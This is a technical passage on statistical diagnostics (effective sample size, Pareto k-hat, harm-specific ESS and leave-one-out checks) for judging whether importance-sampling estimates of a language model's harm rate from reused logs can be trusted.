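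Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance-based rules require more samples than necessary, and that the right number is roughly exp(L), where L is the KL divergence. More precisely, let s be the typical spread of the log weight over the target's outputs. Multiplying exp(L) by the exponential of a few times s gives enough samples, and dividing by the same factor gives too few. In their examples s grows more slowly than L, so exp(L) is a good guide to the order of magnitude for very large systems. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) adds that a requirement of about exp(L) remains meaningful when the weights have infinite variance.

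At moderate sizes, however, the spread matters a lot. In the coin-tossing example, exp(KL) is about 3,700, while 1 + χ² is about 2.8 million. But 3,700 samples are far too few, because they would contain, on average, less than one result with 68 or more heads out of 100, which the target produces about 70% of the time. The theorem doesn't give a practical safe number either, since Owen calculates that its guarantee of 95% confidence requires more than 6.55 × 10¹² times exp(KL) samples. In practice, exp(KL) is most useful for ruling out a log that is clearly too small.

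The required number of samples also depends on the harm. For a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target's distribution with its distribution over harmful outputs only. If A and B are the same model, the KL divergence is then log(1/μ), where μ is the probability of a harmful output, and the required sample size is about 1/μ, as in plain sampling.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues replaced this range with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026). As the problem gets harder and n grows, the ratio of the ordinary estimate to the true harm rate converges to 1 if and only if w/(nμ) converges to zero for harmful outputs drawn from the target. This means that a typical harmful output from B, if it appeared in the log, should contribute only a small part of the harm rate. For the earlier harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a weight of 100,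 the log would need many more than 100,000 outputs.

An evaluator can't verify this condition from A's logs alone, because it concerns harmful outputs from B. But a few known examples of B's harmful behaviour, from red-teaming or user reports, are enough for a partial check. If any example has such a low probability under A that the example's weight is close to or above nμ, where μ is a plausible harm rate, the log is too small to measure that behaviour.

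### High and low values that mislead

Elvira and colleagues tested how well the formula approximates Kong's original ratio of variances. They estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution by sampling from another normal. When they shifted the mean of the sampling distribution, the computed ESS was always too high, and the error grew with the shift. When they made the sampling distribution wider than the target, the computed ESS was sometimes too low. For moderate widths, the weighted estimate was more accurate than direct sampling, so the true ESS exceeded n, but the formula never gives a value above n.

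A low ESS alone is not a reason to reject an ordinary estimate when the logging model was built to be harmful. Suppose the logging model is harmful half the time and the target is harmful once in 10,000 times. For simplicity, suppose also that all harmful outputs have the same weight, and all harmless ones do too. The ESS is then 50% of the sample size, but the ordinary estimate from 10,000 outputs is as accurate as plain sampling with about 100 million, because the harmful outputs are plentiful and contribute equally.

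A high ESS can also be uninformative about a rare harm. If the logging model and the target model are identical, every weight is 1 and the ESS equals the number of logged outputs, however rare the harm. But at a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a log of 10,000 outputs will usually contain no harmful outputs. The ESS compares weighted sampling with sampling directly from the target, and here 10,000 direct samples would also be too few.

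The ESS also does not depend on the content of the outputs. Some methods resample the log, drawing outputs in proportion to their weights and then treating them as equally weighted. The ESS is then n, even if the new sample is one output copied n times. An evaluator should therefore compute the ESS before resampling. *Learning to Bias* (2026) does this for particle filters, which track a changing state with weighted samples. It also reports accuracy, because the ESS alone does not establish it.

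The derivation also assumes that all outputs come from one logging model. If an evaluator pools logs from several models, the computed ESS can be far too high or far too low. In one test, Elvira and colleagues used three sampling distributions that together matched the target. When they drew the same number of samples from each, the true ESS was about seven times the computed one.

They conclude that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Dutta, Liu and Tang accept it as a practical approximation for self-normalized estimates but not as a general measure of uncertainty, partly because it doesn't account for how much the outcome varies. Their milder view seems right for reused logs. The ESS takes almost no computation, and a value of 5 from 10,000 outputs is a good reason to distrust a self-normalized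 harm rate.

### Other measures of concentration

Several alternatives to ESS also measure how many outputs carry the estimate, but give the largest weights more or less influence. The simplest is the largest self-normalized weight, max vᵢ, or its inverse, where the weights vᵢ sum to 1. Another is the perplexity of the weights, exp(−Σ vᵢ log vᵢ). *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes perplexity, ESS and 1/max vᵢ as members of one family, in which perplexity reacts least to the largest weights and 1/max vᵢ reacts most.

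The results can differ greatly. Suppose that one of 10,000 outputs has 10% of the total weight and the others share the rest equally. The perplexity is about 5,500, the ESS is 99, and the inverse of the largest share is 10. The largest share is the easiest to interpret for a harm rate. If that output was judged harmful, it alone adds ten percentage points to the self-normalized estimate, so someone should read it and check the verdict.

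Just as the ESS estimates n/(1 + χ²), the perplexity estimates n/exp(KL), which is the quantity in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theory. The perplexity is useful alongside the ESS because a high perplexity with a low ESS suggests that a few outputs dominate a log whose remaining weight is broadly spread. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) uses the ESS to detect severe concentration and an entropy-based count to measure how broadly the rest of the weight is spread. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a study of financial risk, instead reports the ESS with the largest single share of the weight.

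Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer the largest share, averaged over repeated samples of the same size, and suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold. They proved that this average must be small if importance sampling has converged. A small average does not always mean that it has converged, but they expect this to hold in many natural cases. In their coin example, the average stayed stable and showed that small samples had not converged. When they tested a method for counting paths across a 10 × 10 grid, the average was above 0.2 with 1,000 samples, began to get small at around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000. Repeating the sampling adds little work if the evaluator can run A, because the check needs weights but no verdicts.

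### Where the cut-offs come from

Evaluators often reject an estimate if its ESS fraction is below some cut-off, such as 5%, 10% or 50%. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, ruled out importance sampling for a study of stroke treatment because the ESS fraction was 0.21%, which the paper describes as 48 times below the threshold, implying a threshold of 10%. The 5% cut-off has no obvious source, but the 50% cut-off is familiar from particle filters, which conventionally resample when the ESS falls below half the number of samples. Resampling is a routine step that takes little compute, and the rule for triggering it was never meant to show that an estimate is reliable.

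None of the derivations above gives a cut-off for the ESS as a fraction of the number of outputs. Under Kong's assumptions, the standard error of the harm rate is √(μ(1 − μ)/ESS), which depends on the ESS rather than the fraction. At a harm rate of 10%, an ESS of 900 gives a standard error of one percentage point. At a harm rate of 1%, a standard error of a tenth of the rate requires an ESS of 9,900. A fraction of 1% is enough for this with a million outputs, because the ESS is then 10,000, but with 100 outputs even a fraction of 50% gives an ESS of only 50.

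The best argument for a cut-off on the fraction is that low computed values are unreliable. With log-normal weights and 10,000 outputs, the computed ESS is about right when the expected fraction is 37%, roughly a sixth too high at 10%, and about double the correct value at 1.8%. This gives some support for no longer trusting the ESS below a cut-off of 5% or 10%, but only for log-normal weights and logs of about 10,000 outputs.

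Passing an ESS cut-off is weak evidence that an estimate is reliable. Landesberg and Narayan's evened-out weights had an ESS fraction above 80%, enough to pass all three cut-offs, but the estimates made with them still ranked models no better than chance. A better rule is to choose an acceptable standard error, calculate the ESS it requires, and treat a lower ESS as a reason to reject a self-normalized estimate. A higher ESS shows only that the weights in the log are even enough.

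## Pareto k-hat: how heavy the tail of the weights is

The ESS uses only the weights in the log, but the accuracy of an estimate can depend on larger weights that the log happens to lack. Pareto k-hat uses the largest weights in the log to estimate how quickly weights become rarer as they get larger. The evaluator can then judge whether the log is big enough to contain the weights that the estimate's accuracy depends on.

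Suppose that 80 outputs have weights above 50, 40 have weights above 100, and 20 have weights above 200. Each time the threshold doubles, the number of outputs above it halves, so the outputs between 100 and 200 add about as much to the total weight as those between 50 and 100. If the pattern continues, every later doubling adds about the same amount, including the doublings beyond the largest weight in the log. The average weight never converges, however many outputs the evaluator collects. If each doubling left only a sixteenth of the outputs, the larger weights would add little to the total.

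### The generalized Pareto tail

Statisticians describe this behaviour with a shape parameter, k. Far enough up the tail, a fraction 2^(−1/k) of the outputs above any given weight are also above twice that weight. The last two columns show how much each doubling of the weight contributes compared with the one before it.

| k | Outputs left after each doubling | Contribution to the average weight | Contribution to the average squared weight |
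|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | × 0.13 | × 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 25% | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 0.7 | 37% | × 0.74 | × 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | × 1 | × 2 |

The variance depends on the average squared weight. At k = 0.5, each range of tail weights from w to 2w adds the same amount to that average, so the variance is infinite when k is 0.5 or more. The average weight is infinite when k is 1 or more. In general, the average of wᵐ, called the m-th moment, is finite only if m is less than 1/k.

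The generalized Pareto distribution is a formula for such tails that also covers lighter ones. For weights above a threshold u, the probability of exceeding u by more than x is

(1 + kx/σ)^(−1/k)

where σ sets the scale. As k approaches zero this becomes an exponential tail, exp(−x/σ), and for negative k the weights have an upper limit. The formula is widely useful because of a theorem from the 1970s by Pickands and by Balkema and de Haan. They proved that, under conditions most textbook distributions satisfy, the part above a high enough threshold is approximately generalized Pareto whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

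The weights sometimes follow a Pareto distribution exactly. For example, if the target is exponential with rate 1 and the logging distribution is exponential with a higher rate λ, k = 1 − 1/λ. When the logging distribution has a third of the target's mean (λ = 3), k is 0.67, so the variance of the weights is infinite even though neither distribution is unusual.

Hill's estimator, an older way to estimate k, averages log(w/u) over the weights w above the threshold u. Its reciprocal estimates the Hill tail index, α = 1/k, so k = 0.7 corresponds to an index of about 1.4. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) uses "tail index" for α, but *Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index* (2025) uses it for k, so a low tail index means a heavy tail in the first paper and a light tail in the second.

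Hill's estimator is never negative, so it cannot identify weights with an upper limit. It is also sensitive to the threshold, and *Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index* notes that counting one more value as part of the tail can change the result substantially. Earlier researchers used Hill's estimator or a maximum-likelihood fit to test whether k was below 0.5. In the 2017 version of their paper, Vehtari and colleagues argued that the value of k is more informative than a yes-or-no test, because convergence slows gradually as k rises.

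### The algorithm

The current version of the method, published by Vehtari and colleagues in 2024, computes k-hat and smooths the largest weights in one procedure. For a log of S outputs, the steps are:

1. Sort the raw weights and take the largest M as the tail, where M is the smaller of 0.2S and 3√S, rounded down. For 10,000 outputs, M is 300. The next largest weight is the threshold u.
2. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to these M weights to get estimates of k and σ.
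3. Pull the estimate of k slightly towards 0.5 by replacing it with (M·k + 5)/(M + 10). The result is k-hat.
4. Replace the M tail weights, from smallest to largest, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The z-th smallest becomes u + (σ/k)·[(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1], which approximates the value one would expect at that rank.
5. Reduce any new weight that exceeds the largest raw weight to that raw weight.
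6. Issue a warning if k-hat is above min(1 − 1/log₁₀S, 0.7).

The tail size in step 1 is a compromise between using too few weights, which makes the fit noisy, and using so many that some don't follow the tail's pattern. Vehtari and colleagues chose the rule after extensive experiments and found that its exact form made little difference. For step 2 they use a method by Zhang and Stephens, which tries a range of values for σ/k, finds the best k for each, and averages the values of σ/k, with better-fitting values counting more. The final estimate of k is the best k for that average σ/k.

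For example, suppose that 10,000 outputs give u = 10, σ = 5 and k-hat = 0.6, and that the three largest raw weights are 900, 180 and 160. The smoothing formula replaces them with 389, 202 and 149. The same output still has the largest weight, but that weight is less than half its raw value. If the largest raw weight had been 250, step 5 would have reduced the 389 to 250.

An evaluator can use k-hat as a check without using the smoothed weights, but the rules for interpreting it assume smoothing. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that ordinary importance sampling becomes unstable once k-hat exceeds 0.5, so 0.5 is the safer limit for an unsmoothed estimate.

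### Required sample sizes and thresholds

For k well above 0.5, the typical error of the smoothed average weight shrinks in proportion to S^(k−1). Vehtari and colleagues set this expression to 10% and solved for the sample size:

minimum S ≈ 10^(1/(1−k))

They describe the 10% as an ad hoc choice. The same reasoning gives a rough effective sample size of S/10^(k/(1−k)), which they call optimistic.

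| k-hat | Minimum number of outputs | Rough ESS from 10,000 outputs | Increase in outputs that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | about 5 times |
| 0.6 | 316 | 316 | about 6 times |
| 0.7 | 2,154 | 46 | about 10 times |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 1 | about 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | below 1 | about 1,000 times |

Solving the first formula for k-hat gives the largest acceptable value for a log of S outputs, 1 − 1/log₁₀S. This is 0.5 for 100 outputs, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.75 for 10,000. However, the limit is capped at 0.7, because above that point the error comes mainly from the bias that smoothing introduces, which a standard error computed from the weights does not include. A larger log can still reduce the error there, but the evaluator can no longer measure that error reliably.

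loo's *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)*, the documentation of a widely used statistics package, turns this into four cases:

- **Below min(1 − 1/log₁₀S, 0.7):** the smoothed estimate and its standard error are reliable.
- **Between 1 − 1/log₁₀S and 0.7:** the log is too small, and collecting more outputs may help. This case arises only with fewer than about 2,200 outputs.
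- **Between 0.7 and 1:** both the estimate and its standard error have a large bias.
- **1 or above:** the fitted tail has an infinite mean, so neither the estimate nor its standard error is well defined.

Older papers often use fixed cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7, which are too lenient for small logs. In an example from Stan, the statistical software project that distributes these diagnostics, 400 draws had a k-hat of 0.64. That is below 0.7 but above the limit of 0.62 for 400 draws, and the estimated minimum sample size was 560 draws.

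An estimated harm rate can be imprecise even when k-hat passes the threshold. A log of exactly the minimum size has a rough ESS of 10, whatever its k-hat. A log of 10,000 outputs with a k-hat of 0.7 has a rough ESS of 46, which implies a standard error of 4.4 percentage points at a harm rate of 10%. The minimum sample size is for estimating the average weight to within about 10%, so an evaluator usually needs a much larger log to measure a rare harm.

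The rule is nevertheless much stricter than Chatterjee and Diaconis's theory, which requires exp(KL) samples. Vehtari and colleagues show that, for Pareto weights, the logarithms of both requirements grow in proportion to 1/(1 − k) as k approaches 1, but the constants of proportionality are very different. For the exponential example with k = 0.8, exp(KL) is about 11, while the k-hat rule requires 100,000 samples.

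### The simulations behind the rules

The main test used the exponential example, where the true k is known. Vehtari and colleagues varied the logging distribution so that k ran from 0.1 to 0.95, repeated each simulation 10,000 times, and recorded how many draws it took to bring the typical error down to 0.05. The required number of draws grew with k much as the formula predicts, even below 0.5, where the derivation doesn't strictly apply. Above 0.7, it quickly became impractically large.

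They then repeated the exercise with normal and Student-t distributions in up to 64 dimensions, where the weights are not exactly Pareto. Smoothing gave the smallest error in almost all cases, and k-hat still predicted roughly how fast the error shrank. For some weights with a high upper limit, the error shrank faster than k-hat predicted, so k-hat made those estimates look less reliable than they were.

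The most realistic test used 105 statistical models, each predicting the level of one protein in 283 breast tumours. The researchers wanted to know how well each model would predict a tumour it had not been fitted to. Refitting every model without each tumour in turn would have taken 125 days, so they reweighted draws from the models fitted to all the data. For the cases with high k-hat, they also refitted the models and compared the results. The computed standard errors were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 but failed above it. The standard models produced 352 cases above 0.7, and a version less sensitive to outliers produced 53.

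None of these tests used text, where the weight is a product over hundreds of tokens and the distribution may have separate clusters of behaviour. The 0.7 threshold is therefore better supported for statistical models than for language models.

### Why finite variance is not enough

A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses. If A can produce each of them, the weights are bounded and their variance is finite. In theory, then, k is never positive for a language model, and the estimate eventually converges at the usual rate. This guarantee has little practical value because the largest possible weight may be so large that no log will contain a weight close to it.

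Log-normal weights have the same problem. All their moments are finite and their true k is 0, but a log of ordinary size can look as if it came from a distribution with infinite variance. The table uses the earlier example, in which the difference between B's and A's log-probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token. The k-hat values are approximate and come from fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 3% of each log-normal distribution, the tail the algorithm uses for 10,000 outputs.

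| Tokens | Expected ESS | Typical computed ESS | Typical k-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,679 | 3,700 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 183 | 350 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 30 | 1.0 |

A log of 10,000 responses, each 1,000 tokens long, has on average 300 weights above the threshold, 179 above twice the threshold, 102 above four times, 56 above eight times and 29 above sixteen times. Each doubling of the cutoff leaves roughly half the responses, as in a tail with k = 1. The fraction left after each doubling falls as the weights grow, but it reaches a quarter, the value for k = 0.5, only at weights that A produces about once in a billion responses. Even with a million responses, k-hat would be above 0.8.

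In this case k-hat is the more useful warning, because a k-hat of 1.0 correctly indicates that the log is useless, while a computed ESS of 30 suggests a noisy but usable estimate. For 400-token responses, k-hat is below the threshold, which is reasonable, although the computed ESS is about twice what it should be.

Real token ratios are less regular than this. Li and colleagues measured the ratios that arise when one version of a model generates text and a later version trains on it. If the log ratios had followed a normal distribution, 28% of tokens would have had a ratio below 0.5. Only 11% did, because most ratios stayed near 1 and a few tokens accounted for most of the difference. In a larger model, the measured ESS fraction fell below 0.5 three training steps earlier than the normal formula predicted. An evaluator should therefore compute k-hat from the actual response weights instead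 of deriving it from an average difference per token.

Adding dimensions to a statistical problem has a similar effect to lengthening a response. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a Student-t distribution to estimate properties of a normal one. The Student-t has heavier tails, so the weights were bounded, which textbooks recommend as a safeguard. With 128 dimensions, only a few weights were noticeably above zero. With 1,024 dimensions, the upper limit on the weights was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far beyond any weight in the sample. As the number of dimensions grew, k-hat rose past 0.7, correctly indicating the failure.

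### When k-hat and the ESS disagree

A log can have a low ESS and a low k-hat. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs have weights spread evenly between 13 and 17, and the rest have weights of 0.25. The ESS is about 860, or 9% of the log, which is below some common cut-offs. But the largest 300 weights are similar in size, so k-hat is negative. The estimate is less precise than one from 10,000 equally weighted outputs, but its standard error is probably about right. At a harm rate of 10%, the standard error is one percentage point, which may be precise enough.

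The opposite can also happen. Suppose 9,700 outputs have weights of 0.97 and the other 300 follow a generalized Pareto tail with u = 1, σ = 0.2 and k = 0.8. The largest weight is typically around 40. The computed ESS is about 8,000, but a k-hat near 0.8 fails the threshold. For common harms, k-hat overstates the problem. The tail carries only about 6% of the expected total weight, and a typical log is missing less than one percentage point of that total. The missing weight hardly affects a harm rate of 10%, but it could be several times larger than a harm rate of 0.1%.

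The second case shows that k-hat measures the shape of the tail, not how much of the total weight lies in it. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of the tail also affects the required sample size, but the simple formula leaves it out. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of methods for approximating statistical models, cautions that an approximation with a high k-hat may still be useful. An evaluator who gets a high k-hat with a high ESS should therefore calculate the tail's share of the total weight before rejecting the estimate. If the harm rate is much larger than that share, the tail can have little effect on the estimate, provided that no important weights are missing from the log.

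In most other cases, the ESS gives the approximate size of the error, and k-hat helps show whether the ESS can be trusted. When k-hat is above its threshold, loo's documentation warns that the ESS is too optimistic, and the package leaves the ESS out of its summary table.

Some software also uses "ESS" for a measure of how strongly successive draws depend on each other, which does not measure how uneven the importance weights are. In Stan's example, a variable with an infinite mean had an ESS of 3,976 from 4,000 draws, even though its k-hat was 1.0.

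### Noise in k-hat

K-hat is estimated from only the M tail weights, so it is noisier than one would expect from the size of the log. For a maximum-likelihood fit, the standard error of k in large samples is about (1 + k)/√M, and Zhang and Stephens's method is about as precise. With 10,000 outputs and a k-hat of 0.65, the standard error is 0.095, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.84. The minimum sample size is about 70 at the lower end of that interval and almost two million at the upper end. A k-hat slightly below 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that the log is large enough.

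Sampling more outputs reduces this noise slowly. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which uses Hill's estimator on the rewards of language-model responses, notes that precision depends on the number of values in the tail. Here that number, M, grows with the square root of S, so halving the standard error of k-hat takes 16 times as many outputs.

With only 100 outputs, the tail has 20 weights, and the adjustment towards 0.5 is large. It moves a raw estimate of 0.8 to 0.7, and one of 0.2 to 0.3. With 10,000 outputs, it moves 0.8 only to 0.79. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) tries to extract more information from the same tail by also using derivatives of the probability densities, but text is discrete, so it has no such derivatives.

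The k-hat estimate can also change systematically as the log grows. In one of Vehtari and colleagues' examples, it fell from 0.64 with 100 draws to −0.28 with 100,000 because the larger sample reached the upper limit of the weights. In another, the average estimate rose from 0.43 with 100 draws to 0.55 with 10,000. It is therefore worth comparing k-hat on the first 1,000 outputs with k-hat on all of them, although a difference of 0.2 could easily be noise.

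If missing a heavy tail is worse than a false alarm, the evaluator can bias the estimate toward a heavier tail. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* does this by multiplying the Hill estimate of α by a factor slightly below 1, which corresponds to a higher k. A simple equivalent is to add one standard error to k-hat before comparing it with the threshold.

### Clipped weights and shared prompts

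Clipping the weights makes k-hat look better without adding any information. If 400 of 10,000 weights exceed a cap of 10, the largest 300 weights and the threshold all equal 10 after clipping, which leaves no tail to fit. If only 50 exceed the cap, clipping flattens the top of the tail and makes k-hat too low. The evaluator should therefore compute k-hat from the raw weights, before clipping whole responses or single tokens. Pareto smoothing does not hide a heavy tail in this way, because the smoothed weights follow the fitted tail. In Stan's example, smoothing only lowered k-hat from 0.69 to 0.67 in one case and from 1.0 to 0.98 in another.

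The rules also assume independent outputs. If a log has five responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and all the responses to some prompts have high weights, the 300 tail weights may come from as few as 60 prompts. k-hat is then noisier than the formula implies. A Markov chain sampler makes each draw from the previous one, so its draws are dependent. For such draws, Vehtari and colleagues use a larger tail of 3√(S/R) weights, where R is the effective number of independent draws divided by the actual number of draws. If R were one third, the tail for 10,000 outputs would have 519 weights instead of 300.

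The threshold can also change. loo calculates it from the actual number of draws and gives a warning that this is too lenient when the draws are equivalent to fewer than about 2,200 independent ones. With 2,000 outputs and R equal to one third, the threshold should be about 0.65 instead of 0.70. Nobody has tested these adjustments on responses that share prompts, so it is safer to count the distinct prompts among the tail weights, then recompute k-hat several times with one randomly chosen response per prompt. If the results differ widely, a few prompts are determining k-hat.

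### Weights that the log does not contain

A k-hat above the threshold is evidence that the log lacks important weights, but the log can also lack them when k-hat is below the threshold. Vehtari notes in *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates* that any such estimate can use only what has been observed. The fitted tail predicts larger weights well if they continue the pattern of the smaller ones, but it cannot predict a separate group of responses with much larger weights if the log contains none of them.

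The earlier example of a rare harm with a weight of 100 is one such case, because most logs of 10,000 outputs don't contain that harm. If A and B otherwise behave alike, all the weights in a log without the harm are close to 1, and k-hat gives no warning. The sampler that matched one of eight clusters exactly would also pass the k-hat check, because its weights are almost equal.

Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy tail can look light in a constructed example, but they call the example artificial and report seeing the problem in their own applications only with very small samples. Most of those applications approximate a statistical model whose probability varies smoothly, so moderately large weights usually appear before very large ones. A language model can have a rare harmful behaviour, such as a response to a particular trigger phrase, that produces very large weights without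 moderately large ones. The example is therefore realistic for safety evaluation.

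## Checks aimed at the harm rate itself

The ESS and k-hat describe the weights of all the outputs in a log. When harm is rare, the estimated harm rate depends mainly on the weights of a few harmful outputs, and those weights can be very uneven even when the ESS and k-hat look good.

Suppose the judge marks 50 of A's 10,000 responses harmful. One of the 50 has a weight of 200, the other 49 each have a weight of 1, and every harmless response has a weight of 0.98.

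| Responses | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, heavy | 1 | 200 | 200 | 40,000 |
| Harmful, ordinary | 49 | 1 | 49 | 49 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 0.98 | 9,751 | 9,556 |
| All | 10,000 | | 10,000 | 49,605 |

The ordinary and self-normalized estimates of B's harm rate are both 249/10,000, or 2.49%. The average weight is exactly 1. The ESS is about 2,016, or 20% of the log, which passes a cut-off of 5% or 10%. If the harmless weights varied slightly around 0.98, as real ones would, k-hat would be about 0.4 or lower, well below its threshold, because one extreme value among 300 tail weights has little effect on the fit. An evaluator who put the ESS into the usual formula, √(μ(1 − μ)/ESS), would report a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. A single response accounts for 80% of the estimate, and without it the estimated harm rate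 would be 0.5%.

### Effective sample size of the harmful outputs

The simplest remedy is to apply the ESS formula to the product of weight and outcome. Harmless outputs have a product of zero, so only the harmful ones count:

harmful ESS = (Σ wᵢhᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢhᵢ)² = 249² / 40,049 = 1.55

The 50 harmful responses are therefore worth about one and a half equally weighted ones. When harm is rare, this number also gives the precision of the estimate. The squared standard error of the ordinary estimate is roughly Σ(wᵢhᵢ)²/n², and the squared estimate is (Σwᵢhᵢ)²/n². Dividing one by the other gives

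standard error / estimate ≈ 1 / √(harmful ESS)

In the example, the standard error is 80% of the estimate, or 2.0 percentage points on an estimate of 2.49%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the harm rate requires a harmful ESS of about 100, just as plain sampling requires about 100 harmful outputs.

Vehtari and colleagues define an outcome-specific ESS differently, as the variance of the outcome divided by the squared standard error of the estimate. For the self-normalized estimate μ̂, with weights vᵢ that sum to 1, they recommend the standard error √Σvᵢ²(hᵢ − μ̂)², which is 1.95 percentage points here. Dividing the variance of B's verdicts, μ̂(1 − μ̂), by the square of this standard error gives 64. The log is therefore about as informative as 64 responses sampled from B, of which one or two would be harmful, which agrees with the harmful ESS of 1.55. But their formula uses the unweighted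 variance of the logged verdicts, which is smaller because A's harm rate is only 0.5%, and so gives 13. Evaluators should therefore say which definition they used. A function in CRAN's *Package {diagis}* computes the ESS for a chosen function of the outputs.

### K-hat of weight times outcome

The evaluator can also estimate k-hat from the products of weight and outcome. Stan's *Pareto diagnostics* describes software that computes k-hat for any average estimated from a finite sample. But when the harm is rare, almost all the products are zero. In the example, the algorithm would take the largest 300 products as the tail, and 250 of them would be zero, so no Pareto distribution would fit the tail.

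For outcomes that can be zero, the 2017 version of the Pareto smoothing paper by Vehtari and colleagues suggests multiplying each weight by √(1 + h²) before computing k-hat, where h is the outcome. An older version of the loo package did this in its function *Compute weighted expectations*. For a yes-or-no verdict, this multiplies the harmful weights by 1.41 and leaves the harmless ones unchanged. When harm is rare, the result is nearly the same as k-hat for the weights as a whole, so it adds little. According to the function's documentation, a small k-hat is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable estimate.

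A better option is to fit the harmful weights alone, because the zeros do not affect the shape of the upper tail. However, this requires many harmful responses. With 50, the tail has ten weights, and the algorithm's adjustment towards 0.5 affects k-hat as much as the data do. With 1,000, the tail has 94 weights, and the standard error of k-hat is still about 0.15. This check is useful for common harms and for logging models that produce many harmful outputs. Otherwise, the harmful ESS and a list of the heaviest harmful responses are more informative.

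The product of the weight and a harm verdict is never larger than the weight, so its true tail cannot be heavier than that of the weights. A reward with no upper limit can make the tail heavier. If rewards can be negative, the evaluator should fit both tails and use the larger k-hat. The self-normalized estimate also depends on the sum of the weights in its denominator, so the evaluator should compute k-hat for the weights as well. Vehtari and colleagues found that the larger of the k-hat values for the product and the weights indicated how well such an estimate performed.

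### The largest contribution and the leave-one-out change

A harmful ESS of 1.55 means that the harm estimate depends mostly on very few responses, but the evaluator still has to find them. The evaluator can do this by dividing each harmful response's weight by the sum of the harmful weights. The heavy response has 2% of the total weight in the log but 80% of the harmful weight. It adds 2 of the 2.49 percentage points in an ordinary estimate of the harm rate.

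Another check is to recompute the estimate with each response left out in turn. Removing the heavy response lowers the self-normalized estimate from 2.49% to 0.50%. Removing any other harmful response changes it by about 0.01 percentage points, and removing a harmless one changes it by about 0.0002. The square root of the sum of the squared changes is close to the standard error, so the changes also show which responses produce the uncertainty, and here nearly all of it comes from the heavy response.

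Recomputing the estimate without each response in turn also identifies influential harmless responses. If the log contained one more harmless response, with a weight of 2,000, the self-normalized estimate would fall from 2.49% to 2.07%, although each harmful response's share of the harmful total would stay the same. When the log has several responses to each prompt, the evaluator should leave out one prompt at a time, along with all its responses. Otherwise, five similar responses to the same prompt could together dominate the estimate even though removing any one of them would change it little.

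### Logging models built to be harmful

With a purpose-built logging model, the checks on overall weights can fail even when the estimate is excellent. The ideal logging model would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target. If the target's harm rate is μ, it gives each harmful output y a probability of B(y)/μ, so every weight equals μ. The ordinary estimate averages n copies of μ, so it is exactly right even when n is 1. The self-normalized estimate divides nμ by nμ and returns 100%.

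Nobody can build this model without already knowing the harm rate, but the closer a logging model comes to it, the less informative the overall diagnostics become. Under the ideal model, the average weight would be μ instead of 1, so the mean-weight test would fail. That failure rules out the self-normalized estimate but not the ordinary one. In general, the ordinary estimate multiplies every harmless output's weight by zero, so a few harmless outputs with enormous weights can make the overall ESS and k-hat very poor without changing the estimate.

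Owen's software project is an example. After the attempt with an ESS of 4.9, he lengthened only the tasks that determine the finishing date and took 200,000 draws. The ESS was 7,470, less than 4% of the draws, but the estimated chance of taking more than 70 days was 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1% of that value. With the same number of draws, plain sampling would have produced about six such projects and an estimate with about 1,200 times the variance. An evaluator with a 5% cut-off on the overall ESS would have rejected a very good estimate.

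The choice of estimate also affects how harmful the logging model should be. Owen notes that the best logging distribution for a self-normalized estimate of a rare event's probability puts only half its draws in the event.

The outcome-specific checks can still miss an incomplete logging model. Owen used a standard method to tune a sampling distribution for the event that at least one of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. The event can happen in two equally likely ways, but the tuned distribution concentrated on one of them, so the estimate was about half the true value. A logging model that produces only some kinds of harmful response can cause the same kind of underestimate, even when the weights on harmful responses are nearly equal and the harmful ESS is high.

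### How Angell and colleagues tested their estimates

Angell and colleagues tested purpose-built logging models on five safety-trained language models and 313 harmful requests. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with one from 10,000 direct samples of the target, and most of the estimates agreed. As the sample size grew, the weighted estimates approached the 10,000-sample result faster than direct estimates did. They concluded that 1,000 or even 500 weighted samples could replace 10,000 direct ones, which is 10 to 20 times fewer. They ran a similar test on two of the models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for made-up facts, with 20 prompts for each. Weighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

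The paper reports no ESS, k-hat or confidence interval for any weighted estimate. Instead, it reports error relative to direct sampling. Where direct sampling is feasible, this comparison is better evidence than any weight diagnostic, because it can expose harmful responses that the logging model never produces. But the comparison has limits at the low harm rates where the method is most useful.

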